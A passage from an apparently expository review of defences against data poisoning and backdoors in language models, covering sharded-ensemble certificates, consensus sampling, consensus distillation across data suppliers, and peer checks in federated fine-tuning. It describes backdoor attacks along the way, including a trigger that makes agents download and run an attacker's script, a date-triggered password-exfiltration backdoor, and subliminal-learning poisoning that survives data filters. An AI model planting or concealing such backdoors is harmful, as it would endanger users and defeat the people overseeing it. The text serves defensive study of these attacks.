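| 500 sub-models, all layers trained | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| 500 sub-models, last three layers trained | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |

For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The highest possible value with 500 shards is about 250. Since every other tool counted as harmful here, the certificate depends on the runner-up, the tool an attacker could most easily make the agent call. Validity is therefore nearly the same as stability of the choice of tool.

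Training all 500 sub-models took less than two hours on one GPU. Answering is slow, because running 500 sub-models one after another at 0.3 seconds each takes 150 seconds. An operator could cut this to 0.3 seconds by running them all at once, but that requires far more hardware for every answer. Training only the last three layers makes answers about six times faster, probably because the 13 unchanged layers give the same result in every sub-model and need to run only once. However, it lowers accuracy by 13 points and the median certificate by a third.

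Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much sharding reduces accuracy. The reduction was large for image classifiers. A pretrained language model should lose less because it starts with much more knowledge, but 67% is still low for an agent that acts on someone's behalf.

### What the shared base model contributes

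A certificate of 249 implies that nearly all 500 sub-models chose the same tool. Their fine-tuning data can't fully explain this agreement. A shard of 100 examples contains at most 100 of the 150 tools, and the average tool appears less than once per shard. For many requests, most of the sub-models had probably never seen an example of the right tool in fine-tuning. They must have relied largely on abilities they all inherited from the base model, such as matching a request to a tool's name.

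However, sub-models in the version that fine-tunes fewer layers shared more weights but agreed less. Shared weights therefore can't explain all of the agreement, and some of it must come from fine-tuning the earlier layers. Perhaps 100 examples are enough to teach every sub-model the same general skill of choosing a tool, whichever tools the examples contain.

The formula for the certificate also has a problem. As printed, it gives the number of votes the target has at the end of the attack, when it should give the number the target must gain. The two are the same only if the target starts with no votes. If two tools split the vote 300 to 200, moving 51 votes changes the winner, but the formula gives 250. If Ghitu and Wicker used the printed formula in the experiment, a median of 249 could come from divided votes as easily as from near-unanimous ones, and the real guarantee could be much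 weaker.

Even a correctly calculated certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. If someone poisoned the base model's pretraining data, every sub-model inherits the flaw, and all of them may give the attacker's answer. This is a realistic danger only if the backdoor survives fine-tuning on clean data, and the evidence on that is mixed. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and found that three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour by fine-tuning a poisoned model to resist it.

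The strongest evidence that such backdoors can survive comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison, then put them through three stages of clean training to turn them into command-line agents. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary texts, such as notes on a software change, but stated that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for a certain command, which downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. After the clean training, the largest model, with four billion parameters, produced the command in 50.9% of attempts when a request contained such a path. For 92.7% of these requests, it produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. On ordinary requests, it performed as well as an unpoisoned model.

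Nobody has fine-tuned a sharded ensemble from a backdoored base model like this one. If enough sub-models kept the backdoor, they would vote together for the malicious command, and it could win with a high certificate. But a single model produced the command only about half the time, so the sub-models might also split their votes. The resulting low certificates would give some warning to a user who checks for them.

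A backdoor that seems to have disappeared can also reduce the amount of data an attacker must poison later. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker first poisoned about 22 of 24,500 fine-tuning examples so that the model would answer harmful requests that included a trigger phrase. Clean training on human preferences then reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. When the attacker also poisoned 1% of the preference data, success rose to nearly 100%. Without the earlier poison, the attacker needed to poison 2% of the preference data in one of the models tested. An operator who shards only the preference data could therefore start from a base model that already contains such a backdoor.

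### Preference training with 20 shards

Ghitu and Wicker also tested free text, using pairs of replies in which people had marked the better one. Training on such pairs makes a model more likely to write the kind of reply people preferred, including refusals of dangerous requests. They divided the pairs into 20 shards and fine-tuned copies of three base models. They measured how often the first token was safe, because many attacks succeed by changing an opening like "Sorry" to "Sure". They also measured the average number of safe tokens from the start of a reply.

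In the validity test, the text to rule out was the reply included in the dataset as helpful but possibly unsafe. A model would rarely write that exact reply, so the test assumed the model had already written the beginning and checked whether it would continue.

| Base model | Changes to training data | First token stable, simple vote | First token stable, run-off | Average stable tokens, run-off | Average tokens before unsafe reply becomes possible |
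|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 94.6% | 100% | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1 | 86.3% | 100% | 8.3 | 20.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.6% | 42.4% | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 1 | 91.8% | 100% | 8.0 | 25.4 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.5% | 53.9% | 1.3 | 8.6 |

The run-off between the two leading tokens certifies about eight tokens against a single changed example, roughly the length of "I'm sorry, but I can't help", and about one token against nine changed examples. Validity lasts longer because the sub-models can vote for different wordings of a safe reply without voting for the unsafe one. Nine changed examples are still very few for a dataset that an operator may have collected from many contractors.

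The multi-turn certificates cover batches of 100 separate test prompts and measure how many of the 100 a single poisoned dataset could affect. By this measure, more than 92% of first tokens are certified valid against nine changes for all three models. But an attacker who wants one harmful answer to one question can use all nine changes on that question, and the ordinary validity certificate covers only 26% to 55% of first tokens against that attack.

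Some of the certified text is also less informative than it appears. When the sub-models voted on phrases of five tokens, later phrases had higher certificates than early ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that the models often fell back on stock refusals, especially when each shard held little data. A high certificate in the middle of a reply may therefore mean only that 20 poorly trained sub-models have memorized the same refusal.

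They conclude from their certificates that ordinary fine-tuning on examples is much more secure than training on preferences. The comparison doesn't support such a general claim, because the tool-calling test had 500 shards and a short list of possible answers, while the preference test had 20 shards and free text.

### An attack in every shard

To test the ensemble against a real attack, Ghitu and Wicker used a method from *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024). The attacker adds the question "What do you think?" to some prompts and rewrites the preferred replies to mention a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration. Attack success is the percentage of replies that mention the name or topic when the question is present, minus the percentage for an unpoisoned model.

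The attack poisoned about 10% of the data, leaving many poisoned examples in every shard. With only 20 shards, the certificates can cover at most about ten changed examples, so they gave no guarantee against this attack. The vote still reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 combinations of model, topic and sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. In the worst case, OLMo-1B with Tesla at the higher temperature, the success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the ensemble. For Qwen1.5-4B with immigration, it fell from 40.5% to 2.9%.

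One likely reason is that the vote suppresses anything the sub-models do only some of the time. If each of 20 sub-models independently mentioned Tesla in 30% of replies, a majority would mention it in only 1.7%. A majority is even less likely in the real vote, because the sub-models have to choose the name at the same point in the reply. If 12 of them would mention Tesla, but four would do so in the first sentence and eight in the third, the name may never get a majority.

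This can't be the whole explanation unless the sub-models differ greatly in where they put the name. If each one mentioned Tesla 48.9% of the time, as the single model did, a majority would still do so in about 37% of replies. The sub-models may also have learned the attack less well. To keep total computation equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each sub-model for 250. At 80 examples a step, the single model processed about 40,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats, and each sub-model about 2,000. The learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, also rose gradually over the first 100 steps, which made up 2% of the single model's training but 40% of each sub-model's.

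A fairer comparison would include one model trained for 250 steps on one shard. If its attack success were also low, short training would explain most of the reduction, and an operator could get the same protection without training 20 models. Ghitu and Wicker don't report this test.

The result is also relevant to whether an attack's effect depends on the percentage of data that is poisoned or the number of poisoned examples. Fu and colleagues reported that the effect rises with the percentage, but in a dataset of fixed size the number rises too, so it is hard to tell which matters. Random sharding reduces the number of poisoned examples in each shard but not the percentage. The attack was weaker on the ensemble, which is consistent with the number mattering, though the shorter training could also explain the result.

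### How many poisoned examples sharding would require

Souly and colleagues provide the best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number needed did depend on how the model was trained. Raising the learning rate 16-fold cut it from 90 to 20. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison, because packing many poisoned examples into one step was less efficient.

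None of these experiments used shards, but if the same counts hold for every sub-model, one can estimate how many examples an attacker would need against a sharded system. An attacker who can't choose where examples go needs enough of them for the average shard to receive the required count, which captures about half of the sub-models. An attacker who knows the rule for assigning examples can target only a bare majority. Both estimates assume that the other sub-models all vote for the correct answer.

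| Poisoned examples needed per sub-model | 20 shards, random | 20 shards, aimed | 500 shards, random | 500 shards, aimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (lowest count for GPT-3.5-turbo) | 1,000 | 550 | 25,000 | 12,550 |
| 250 (gibberish after a trigger, pretraining) | 5,000 | 2,750 | 125,000 | 62,750 |
| 1 (assumed by the certificate) | – | 11 | – | 251 |

Sharding would then multiply the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs by roughly the number of shards, or by half that if the attacker can choose which shards the examples land in. Such an attacker would need 50 to 250 times as many examples as the certificate assumes. The figures based on 250 documents are somewhat high, because Souly and colleagues tested 100 and 250 documents but nothing in between.

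The number of poisoned documents needed also varies with the behaviour. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, 250 documents never produced a working agent backdoor in models of any size. With 2,500 documents, the four-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command on at most 1.4% of triggered requests, even with 32 attempts at each. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model of the same size to send a user's passwords to an attacker whenever the system date was in 2026. Across 161 training runs, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it often did from about 1,000.

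Extrapolating that threshold to the tool-calling ensemble's shards of 100 examples is risky, because Souly and colleagues never fine-tuned on fewer than 1,000 examples, and a fully poisoned shard has no clean examples to show the model when to behave normally. If the threshold did hold, the shards would be too small to teach any sub-model this behaviour, since even a fully poisoned one would fall far short of 750 poisoned examples. But an attacker who just wants the agent to prefer one tool may need only a few.

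Sharding the pretraining data would cover the base model too, but each model would have to be much smaller. Souly and colleagues followed the usual rule of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so their 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens. Under the same rule, splitting that text into ten shards would give the operator ten models with 1.3 billion parameters each instead of the one large model.

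Random sharding also makes sub-models unlikely to disagree when the data is poisoned. Suppose there are 20 shards, and each sub-model learns a backdoor if its shard contains at least 250 poisoned documents. If 4,400 poisoned documents were spread at random, about 2% of the sub-models would learn the backdoor. With 5,600, about 97% would. Disagreement would therefore raise an alarm only if the number of poisoned documents fell between those two figures. With fewer, the attack would fail unnoticed, and with more, the sub-models would agree on the attacker's answer.

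Real thresholds are less sharp, which would widen the range. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mixture of data near the threshold, changing only the random seed, and the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Sub-models with similar amounts of poison could therefore disagree by chance. Dividing the data by source is a more reliable way to make them disagree.

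## Fine-tuned models from different data sources

A developer who buys fine-tuning data from several suppliers can train one sub-model on each supplier's data. But the sub-models will word long answers differently, so a vote on whole answers rarely has a winner.

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) compare probabilities instead. A language model can calculate how likely it was to write any text, even one that another model wrote, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the tokens. If several models could easily have written an answer, it is less likely to come from a flaw in one of them. The idea builds on a copyright-protection method that Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak published in 2023. They trained models on separate parts of a dataset and released only text on which the models agreed.

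### Accepting or rejecting whole answers

Consensus sampling works with any *k* models. The operator chooses *s*, the number of models assumed to be safe, and *R*, the maximum number of attempts. In each attempt, the algorithm picks a model at random, has it write an answer, and finds the probability that every model gives to that answer. It accepts the answer with probability

(average of the *s* smallest probabilities) / (average of all *k* probabilities).

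If it rejects *R* answers in a row, it abstains.

Suppose there are three models and *s* is 2. One answer has a probability of 0.3 under the model that wrote it and 0.001 under each of the others. The two smallest probabilities average 0.001 and all three average about 0.1, so the algorithm accepts the answer about 1% of the time. If all three models give an answer a probability of 0.2, the two averages are equal and the algorithm always accepts it. Long answers have far smaller probabilities than these, but the acceptance rate depends only on the ratio of the two averages.

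The chance that an attempt ends with a particular answer is the chance of writing it times the chance of accepting it. The average over all *k* models cancels out, which leaves the average of the *s* smallest probabilities. In the example, an attempt ends with the suspicious answer with probability 0.001, as if one of the other two models had been writing. Adding these probabilities over all unsafe answers shows that the risk in one attempt is at most the average risk of the *s* safest models, so the risk over *R* attempts is at most *R* times that. If the two safest models each give a dangerous answer one time in a million, five attempts carry a risk of at most five in a million, whatever the third model does. The operator doesn't need to know which models are safe, or even be able to recognize a dangerous answer.

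This is useful for flaws that no inspection can reveal, such as a message that a model hides in an image in a way that provably leaves no trace. Kalai and colleagues tested this with 30 prompts for Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. Two of the three sources ran the model normally, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never released one. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. The test was easy because the two normal sources were the same model, so they gave every image the same probability.

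Separately trained models agree much less. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they would never write the same answer. With three models and an overlap of 0.2 between two safe ones, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9ᴿ after R attempts, which is 59% for five attempts and 12% for twenty. But twenty attempts also allow four times as much risk as five. Overlap shrinks as answers get longer, because small differences in wording multiply. The method therefore works better for short answers with little room for variation, such as yes or no, or a chemical formula.

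If the operator assumes that two of three models are safe, an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in at least two of them. If each model has a different supplier, the attacker has to corrupt two suppliers. The method is less effective against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

### Replacing abstention with a fallback

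*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always gives an answer. If it rejects every attempt, it shortlists the rejected answers that had the highest chances of acceptance, up to *s* of them. It then adds up the *k* − *s* largest probabilities for each one and returns the answer with the largest sum.

With three models and *s* = 2, the sum contains only one probability, so the fallback returns the shortlisted answer with the highest probability from any single model. Suppose the algorithm makes two attempts and rejects both the suspicious answer from before and an ordinary one with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Both go on the shortlist, and the fallback returns the suspicious answer because its highest probability is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary one. With more attempts, the suspicious answer would be less likely to reach the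 shortlist.

The fallback also adds a term to the risk bound, (1 − *Z*)ᴿ × *ρ*, where *Z* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *ρ* is the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats this term as negligible when the number of attempts, *R*, is large, but *Z* may be tiny for long answers. If *Z* is 0.0001, the algorithm still falls back 90% of the time after 1,000 attempts.

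In simulations with a minority of unsafe models, the new method returned a safe model's answer for 82.9% of requests, compared with 20.4% for ordinary consensus sampling. Most of the difference comes from abstention. Consensus sampling abstained on 71.8% of requests, and about 72% of the answers it gave came from safe models. The difference was much larger when the unsafe models colluded. The new method returned a safe model's answer for 67.9% of requests, while only about 9% of the answers from consensus sampling came from safe models. These figures classify answers by which model wrote them, so a harmless answer from an unsafe model counts against consensus sampling.

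### Flaws that come with a source

Some suppliers' data can change a model in ways that are hard to predict from reading the data. One example is emergent misalignment, which *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes as broad but uneven misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Suppliers can cause such changes without intending to. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) mentions researchers who fine-tuned a model on bird names, at first overlooking that the names were archaic, and found that it behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century.

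In subliminal learning, a model picks up a behaviour from data that appears unrelated to it. Researchers tell a model that it loves owls, ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining replies, and the copy often starts naming owls as its favourite animal.

The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the first model writes. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proved that these numbers are, on average, more probable with the instruction than without it. Training on them therefore pushes the copy towards behaving as if it had received the instruction. A single list has little influence. The correlation between how much more probable the instruction made a list and the list's immediate effect on the copy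 was 0.05 to 0.27. For groups of lists over 200 training steps, it was 0.77 to 0.85. Someone checking the data one example at a time would probably find nothing.

Developers usually make many sub-models from one base model by training LoRA adapters (added weights), which also makes this kind of flaw more likely to spread. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found instead that the effect grew steadily as the adapter shrank. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving model, a fully fine-tuned copy named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a copy with the smallest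 adapter did so 87% of the time. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more data.

Filtering each supplier's data may not be enough. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into a poisoning attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. Feng and colleagues report that later studies found people and language models could often spot traces of the planted preference in such data.

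### Keeping what the sources share

Narang and colleagues developed Multi-Source Consensus Distillation for suppliers whose data is meant to teach the same skill. The method assumes that more suppliers teach the wanted behaviour than share any one flaw. A certificate based on the number of poisoned examples is of little use here, because a dishonest supplier could corrupt every example it sends.

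The developer fine-tunes a separate sub-model, which the paper calls a teacher, on each supplier's data. The sub-models then jointly write a new answer to every training prompt, combining their probabilities at each token. The developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on these new answers. The student never trains on the suppliers' original answers, and it runs alone after training, so each answer takes no more computation than usual.

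Averaging the probabilities would not remove a flaw. If sub-model A has learned to prefer eagles and sub-model B hasn't changed, the average would still give "eagle" a higher probability than the base model does when the next word is an animal.

| | Eagle | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and sub-model B | 2% | 58% | 40% |
| Sub-model A | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ordinary average | 21% | 47% | 32% |
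| Geometric average | 10.4% | 53.4% | 36.2% |
| Minimum rule | 3.2% | 58.1% | 38.7% |
| Base-relative rule | 2% | 58% | 40% |

The ordinary average keeps half of A's increase. The geometric average, which multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root and then rescales, still makes "eagle" five times as likely as in the base model. A developer might instead train one model and penalize it for moving away from any of the sub-models. Narang and colleagues proved that with two sub-models, minimizing the penalty alone gives one of these averages, depending on the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

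The minimum rule gives each token the smallest probability that any sub-model gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the example, the minimums are 2%, 36% and 24%, which add up to 62%, so rescaling raises "eagle" from 2% to 3.2%.

The base-relative rule looks at how each sub-model has changed. Let Δᵢ be the probability of a token under sub-model *i* minus its probability under the base model, *p*₀. Before rescaling, the token's score is

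- *p*₀ plus the smallest Δᵢ, if every sub-model raised the probability;
- *p*₀ plus the Δᵢ closest to zero, if every sub-model lowered it;
- *p*₀ in all other cases.

Because B hasn't changed, the rule restores the base model's probabilities exactly.

The minimum rule is better at keeping wanted behaviour. Suppose the base model has a 10% probability of starting a joke, two sub-models raise it to 50% and 38%, and no other token gets probability from both. The minimum rule then makes the joke certain, while the base-relative rule gives it only about 30% because it also restores the base model's probabilities for the tokens on which the sub-models differ.

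### Prefixes, favourite animals and medical advice

In the simplest experiment, two sources each supplied 1,000 answers to ordinary instructions. Every answer ended with a joke, which represented the desired skill. One source's answers began with "Eagle:" and the other's with "Topaz:", which represented the flaws. A student trained with the minimum rule ended 94.1% of its answers (301 of 320) with a joke and never used either prefix. Consensus sampling on whole answers always abstained because neither sub-model would write an answer that began with the other's prefix.

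The next experiment replaced the prefixes with hidden preferences. Each source combined joke examples with number lists from a model told to love pandas or eagles. A student trained with the base-relative rule kept the joke in 86.2% of answers. When asked for its favourite animal, it named pandas 5.2% of the time and eagles 19.6%, compared with 4.6% and 19.8% for the base model. It picked up almost none of either preference, even though it was a LoRA adapter trained on text from copies of its own base model, the conditions in which subliminal learning is strongest.

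In the third experiment, all the sub-models learned a practical skill, sorting short requests by what the user wants, from the same examples. Some also trained on bad medical advice and others on good advice. Used alone, those trained on bad advice gave it in about half of their medical answers. The table shows how many of 80 medical answers were bad when the developer combined four sub-models.

| Method | One bad sub-model | Two bad | Three bad |
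|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Average of the sub-models' weights | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Three-of-four quorum | 1 | 13 | 36 |

Students trained with the base-relative rule gave 4, 3 and 2 bad answers. They sorted 86–88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model. The rule also limited emergent misalignment. Of 320 answers to more general questions, 3 to 5 were misaligned, compared with 12 to 34 after training on all the data or averaging the weights.

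The student doesn't always match the sub-models it learned from. In another test with five bad sub-models and one good one, the base-relative rule produced 5 bad medical answers out of 320, but the student gave 12 and told fewer jokes. Narang and colleagues warn that other differences between the two runs may explain part of this gap.

### How many sources must agree

Requiring every source to agree removes useful behaviour that any one source lacks. When only three of four sources taught the joke, it appeared in none of 128 answers under the minimum rule. A quorum relaxes the requirement by giving each token the *q*-th largest probability among the sub-models. With *q* set to 3, the joke appeared in 104 of 128 answers, still without any prefixes.

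The quorum should be larger than the number of sources that share any one flaw, but no larger than the number that teach the wanted behaviour. In the medical results, bad answers became more common when the quorum broke this rule. Under the three-of-four quorum, 1 of 80 answers was bad with one bad sub-model, 13 with two, and 36 with three. Two bad sub-models can't form a quorum of three by themselves, but they can keep the scores of safe tokens low. Rescaling then magnifies whatever small probability the good sub-models give to bad advice.

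Unanimity has a similar weakness, because one bad sub-model can block safe wording. That may be why the minimum rule gave more bad answers than the quorum when only one sub-model was bad, but the test used just 16 different medical questions, so the gap could be due to chance. The base-relative rule did well even with three bad sub-models because it fell back on a base model that rarely gave bad advice. If the base model had a backdoor, the same fallback could preserve the backdoor.

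Different wording can also hide agreement. When one source introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept only 5 of 128. Narang and colleagues then had each sub-model write several short continuations at every step and let those with similar meanings count as support for each other, which raised the number kept to 111. This was an easy case because the software reduced each continuation to its label and only had to recognize that "joke" and "humor" are related.

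### Agreement between sources that aren't independent

Agreement shows how many sources support an answer, which may still be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical language models that reach a consensus over several rounds. When given evidence against their answer, the models abandoned a wrong consensus only 14.0–26.5% of the time and a correct one 3.3–5.5% of the time.

One company could also sell data under several names and so create the agreement by itself. A source that knows the consensus rule might design its data to get around it, which Narang and colleagues did not test. Their sources were also less varied than real suppliers would be. In the medical experiment, the bad sub-models were all trained on the same bad advice and differed only in their random seeds, as did the good ones. In the joke experiments, one model wrote all the answers. These tests show that the rules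 can separate a shared behaviour from an unshared one when researchers arrange the difference, but not whether data from real suppliers differs in the way the rules require. Separate suppliers might copy the same websites or generate their examples with the same commercial model, and so share the same flaws.

### Recording the disagreement

An operator could also record the disagreement that these methods suppress. Under the minimum rule, the total before rescaling measures how much the sub-models agree on the next token. It was 62% in the eagle example and would be 100% for identical sub-models. The operator could log every token for which the total was low, along with the sub-model that differed from the others.

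Narang and colleagues did not test such a log, but one of their experiments suggests what it might record. They ran two versions of Kimi K2.6, a large model they couldn't fine-tune, with instructions that made one slightly inclined to think of pandas and the other to think of eagles. The model's provider reported only the most likely tokens, so the minimum rule had to abstain when the two versions had none of these in common. It abstained on 44 of 200 questions about favourite animals, in the middle of the animal's name or just after it, where the two versions differed.

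Used as an alarm, the rule would have flagged 22% of the animal questions, but also 15% of ordinary requests (12 of 80), such as writing a short email. Longer replies give the two versions more chances to differ, which may explain some of the false alarms. The rule worked better with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, abstaining on 1 of 80 ordinary requests and 61 of 200 animal questions. In earlier trials with that model, a more strongly worded preference caused abstention on about three quarters of the animal questions, so a stronger flaw should be easier to notice.

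Consensus sampling could provide a similar warning. In the test with hidden card numbers, its formula gives an image that hides a number almost no chance of acceptance and an ordinary image a 75% chance. Recording these probabilities would have distinguished the two kinds of image, which look equally innocent. But when separately trained models write long answers, even harmless answers may have a low chance of acceptance.

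Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's probabilities. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned 108 models on data that included poison for one task, such as writing verse. They ranked 141 tasks by how much each model's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's. The poisoned task was among the top three for 73 models but came first for only 12, because some other tasks changed more for harmless reasons. To tell the difference, they had to search the answers for recurring words and phrases that the base model never used. The full method named the right task for 56 of the 108 models and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Comparing sub-models from several suppliers might remove some of the harmless changes, since all the sub-models learn the intended task, but this is untested.

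Raising an alarm also requires prompts that bring out the flaw. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a model trained on number lists from a model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when given no system prompt. Feng and colleagues found that many models gave their own name, "Qwen", when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the animal they had learned to prefer when answering everyday questions.

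Disagreement between models can help trace a bad answer to its source once something else has revealed the answer as bad. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* includes a feedback step for answers that an evaluator later judges unsafe. The step identifies the model that gave the answer the highest probability and leaves that model out of similar tasks. In simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. If each sub-model were trained on one supplier's data, a developer could use the same step to decide whose data to inspect first.

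## Training participants who check one another's updates

Some organisations can't send their data to a developer. Privacy rules may stop a group of hospitals from pooling patient records, for example, even though a model trained on all of them would probably be better than one trained by any single hospital. Federated learning lets them train a model together. A central server sends each participant a copy of the model, each participant trains its copy on its own data, and the server averages the resulting changes, or updates, into a new shared model. They repeat this for many rounds. In decentralised learning, there is no server, and each participant sends its model directly to a few neighbours and averages the models it receives with its own.

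The participants' slices of data are usually skewed because nobody chooses how they differ. Hospitals, for example, treat different populations. They may also measure similar variables under different protocols, as Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*.

Because participants merge their models after every round, a flaw in one soon spreads to the others. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on a network of 16 participants, each with three neighbours. A single attacker's backdoor eventually worked about 60% of the time on the honest participants' models. When the honest participants discarded 75% of the attacker's updates, the backdoor still worked 34% of the time. In the 80 rounds after the attacker stopped, its success rate fell by only 30 percentage points. A check therefore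 has to catch most bad updates before anyone merges them.

### Voting on the shared model

In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) had participants in federated learning test each new shared model on their own data and vote on whether to keep it. One experiment divided CIFAR-10 among 100 participants. In each round, the server picked ten at random to train the model and combined their updates. It then sent the new model and the last 21 accepted models to ten randomly chosen checkers.

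Each checker measures the new model's error rates for each class, such as how often it mistakes cars for other things and other things for cars, and calculates how much they have changed since the previous model. Honest training changes these rates gradually, but a new backdoor tends to cause a jump in one or a few classes. If the latest change is more of an outlier than recent changes were on average, the checker votes to reject the model. If five or more checkers vote to reject it, the server goes back to the previous model.

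The server never has to inspect an individual update, which could reveal private data. But a rejection discards the work of all ten trainers and doesn't show which one caused it.

The attacker tried to make the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. The checkers' vote caught all 15 attacks in each setting and rejected 2–3% of clean models. When the server checked alone, using its own small dataset, it also caught every attack but rejected 11–19% of clean models. The checkers made no mistakes on handwritten characters. These results depend on how many earlier models the checkers receive. With about half as many, they missed every attack on the handwriting model, and with about ten more, they missed 20–60% of the attacks on the photograph model.

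Andreina and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the checkers are malicious, but the practical limit is lower because some honest checkers can't see the problem. A participant with no pictures of cars, for instance, might not notice that the model has started to misclassify them. When the attacker tried to keep the error rates normal, up to half of the checkers usually missed the attack. If *m* of the ten checkers are malicious and a share *w* of the honest ones miss the attack, the vote can work only if

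*m* < (1 − *w*)(10 − *m*).

The left side is the number of votes that malicious checkers can cast against a clean model, and the right side is the number of honest votes against a poisoned one. The number of votes required for rejection must fall between them. If *w* is 0.5, the method tolerates at most three malicious checkers. With three, rejection would require four votes, and only three or four of the seven honest checkers would notice the attack. The formula also assumes that honest checkers never reject a clean model. If half of them did, no voting threshold would work.

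In later systems, participants vote on individual updates, so they can remove a bad one and keep the rest. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), participants examine one another's models inside secure hardware that keeps the models confidential. In *FIDELIS* (2025), every participant votes on every update, and an update needs more than half of the votes to be accepted.

### Peer checks on language models

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) introduces Chorus, a similar method for language models. Sixteen participants fine-tuned LoRA adapters for the same base model, and each exchanged adapters with three neighbours over 24 rounds. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word. Such a backdoor is easy to overlook because ordinary models also refuse some requests.

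Each participant that receives an adapter runs two tests on it. The first uses prompts that contain three example requests with answers, followed by a new request. One example pairs a word chosen by the receiver, such as "Placid", with a refusal, and the new request contains the same word. An adapter with a refusal backdoor is more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal, even though "Placid" is not the attacker's trigger. The receiver tries 30 such prompts and flags the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of them. The receivers then share their scores and reject the adapter if a strict majority of them flagged it, such as two out of three.

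The second test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorized. The receivers replace the refusal in the prompt with a helpful answer, collect phrases that the adapter keeps producing anyway, and share them. Each receiver then measures how much the adapter's log-probability for a phrase rises, per token, when the prompt includes that phrase as an example answer. It divides this rise by the rise for its own adapter:

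*r* = (rise for the received adapter) / (rise for the receiver's own adapter).

If neither adapter has memorized the phrase, both rises are similar and *r* is close to 1. An adapter trained to produce the phrase already gives it a high probability, so including it in the prompt makes little difference. For a phrase beginning "I'm sorry, but as an AI assistant", the rise was 1.07 for the receivers' adapters and −0.08 for the attacker's, which gives a ratio of −0.07. Receivers first discard stock phrases that their own adapters have also memorized, then reject an adapter if any remaining phrase has a ratio below 0.1. Each receiver calculates the ratios itself, so a dishonest neighbour can suggest phrases but can't change the result.

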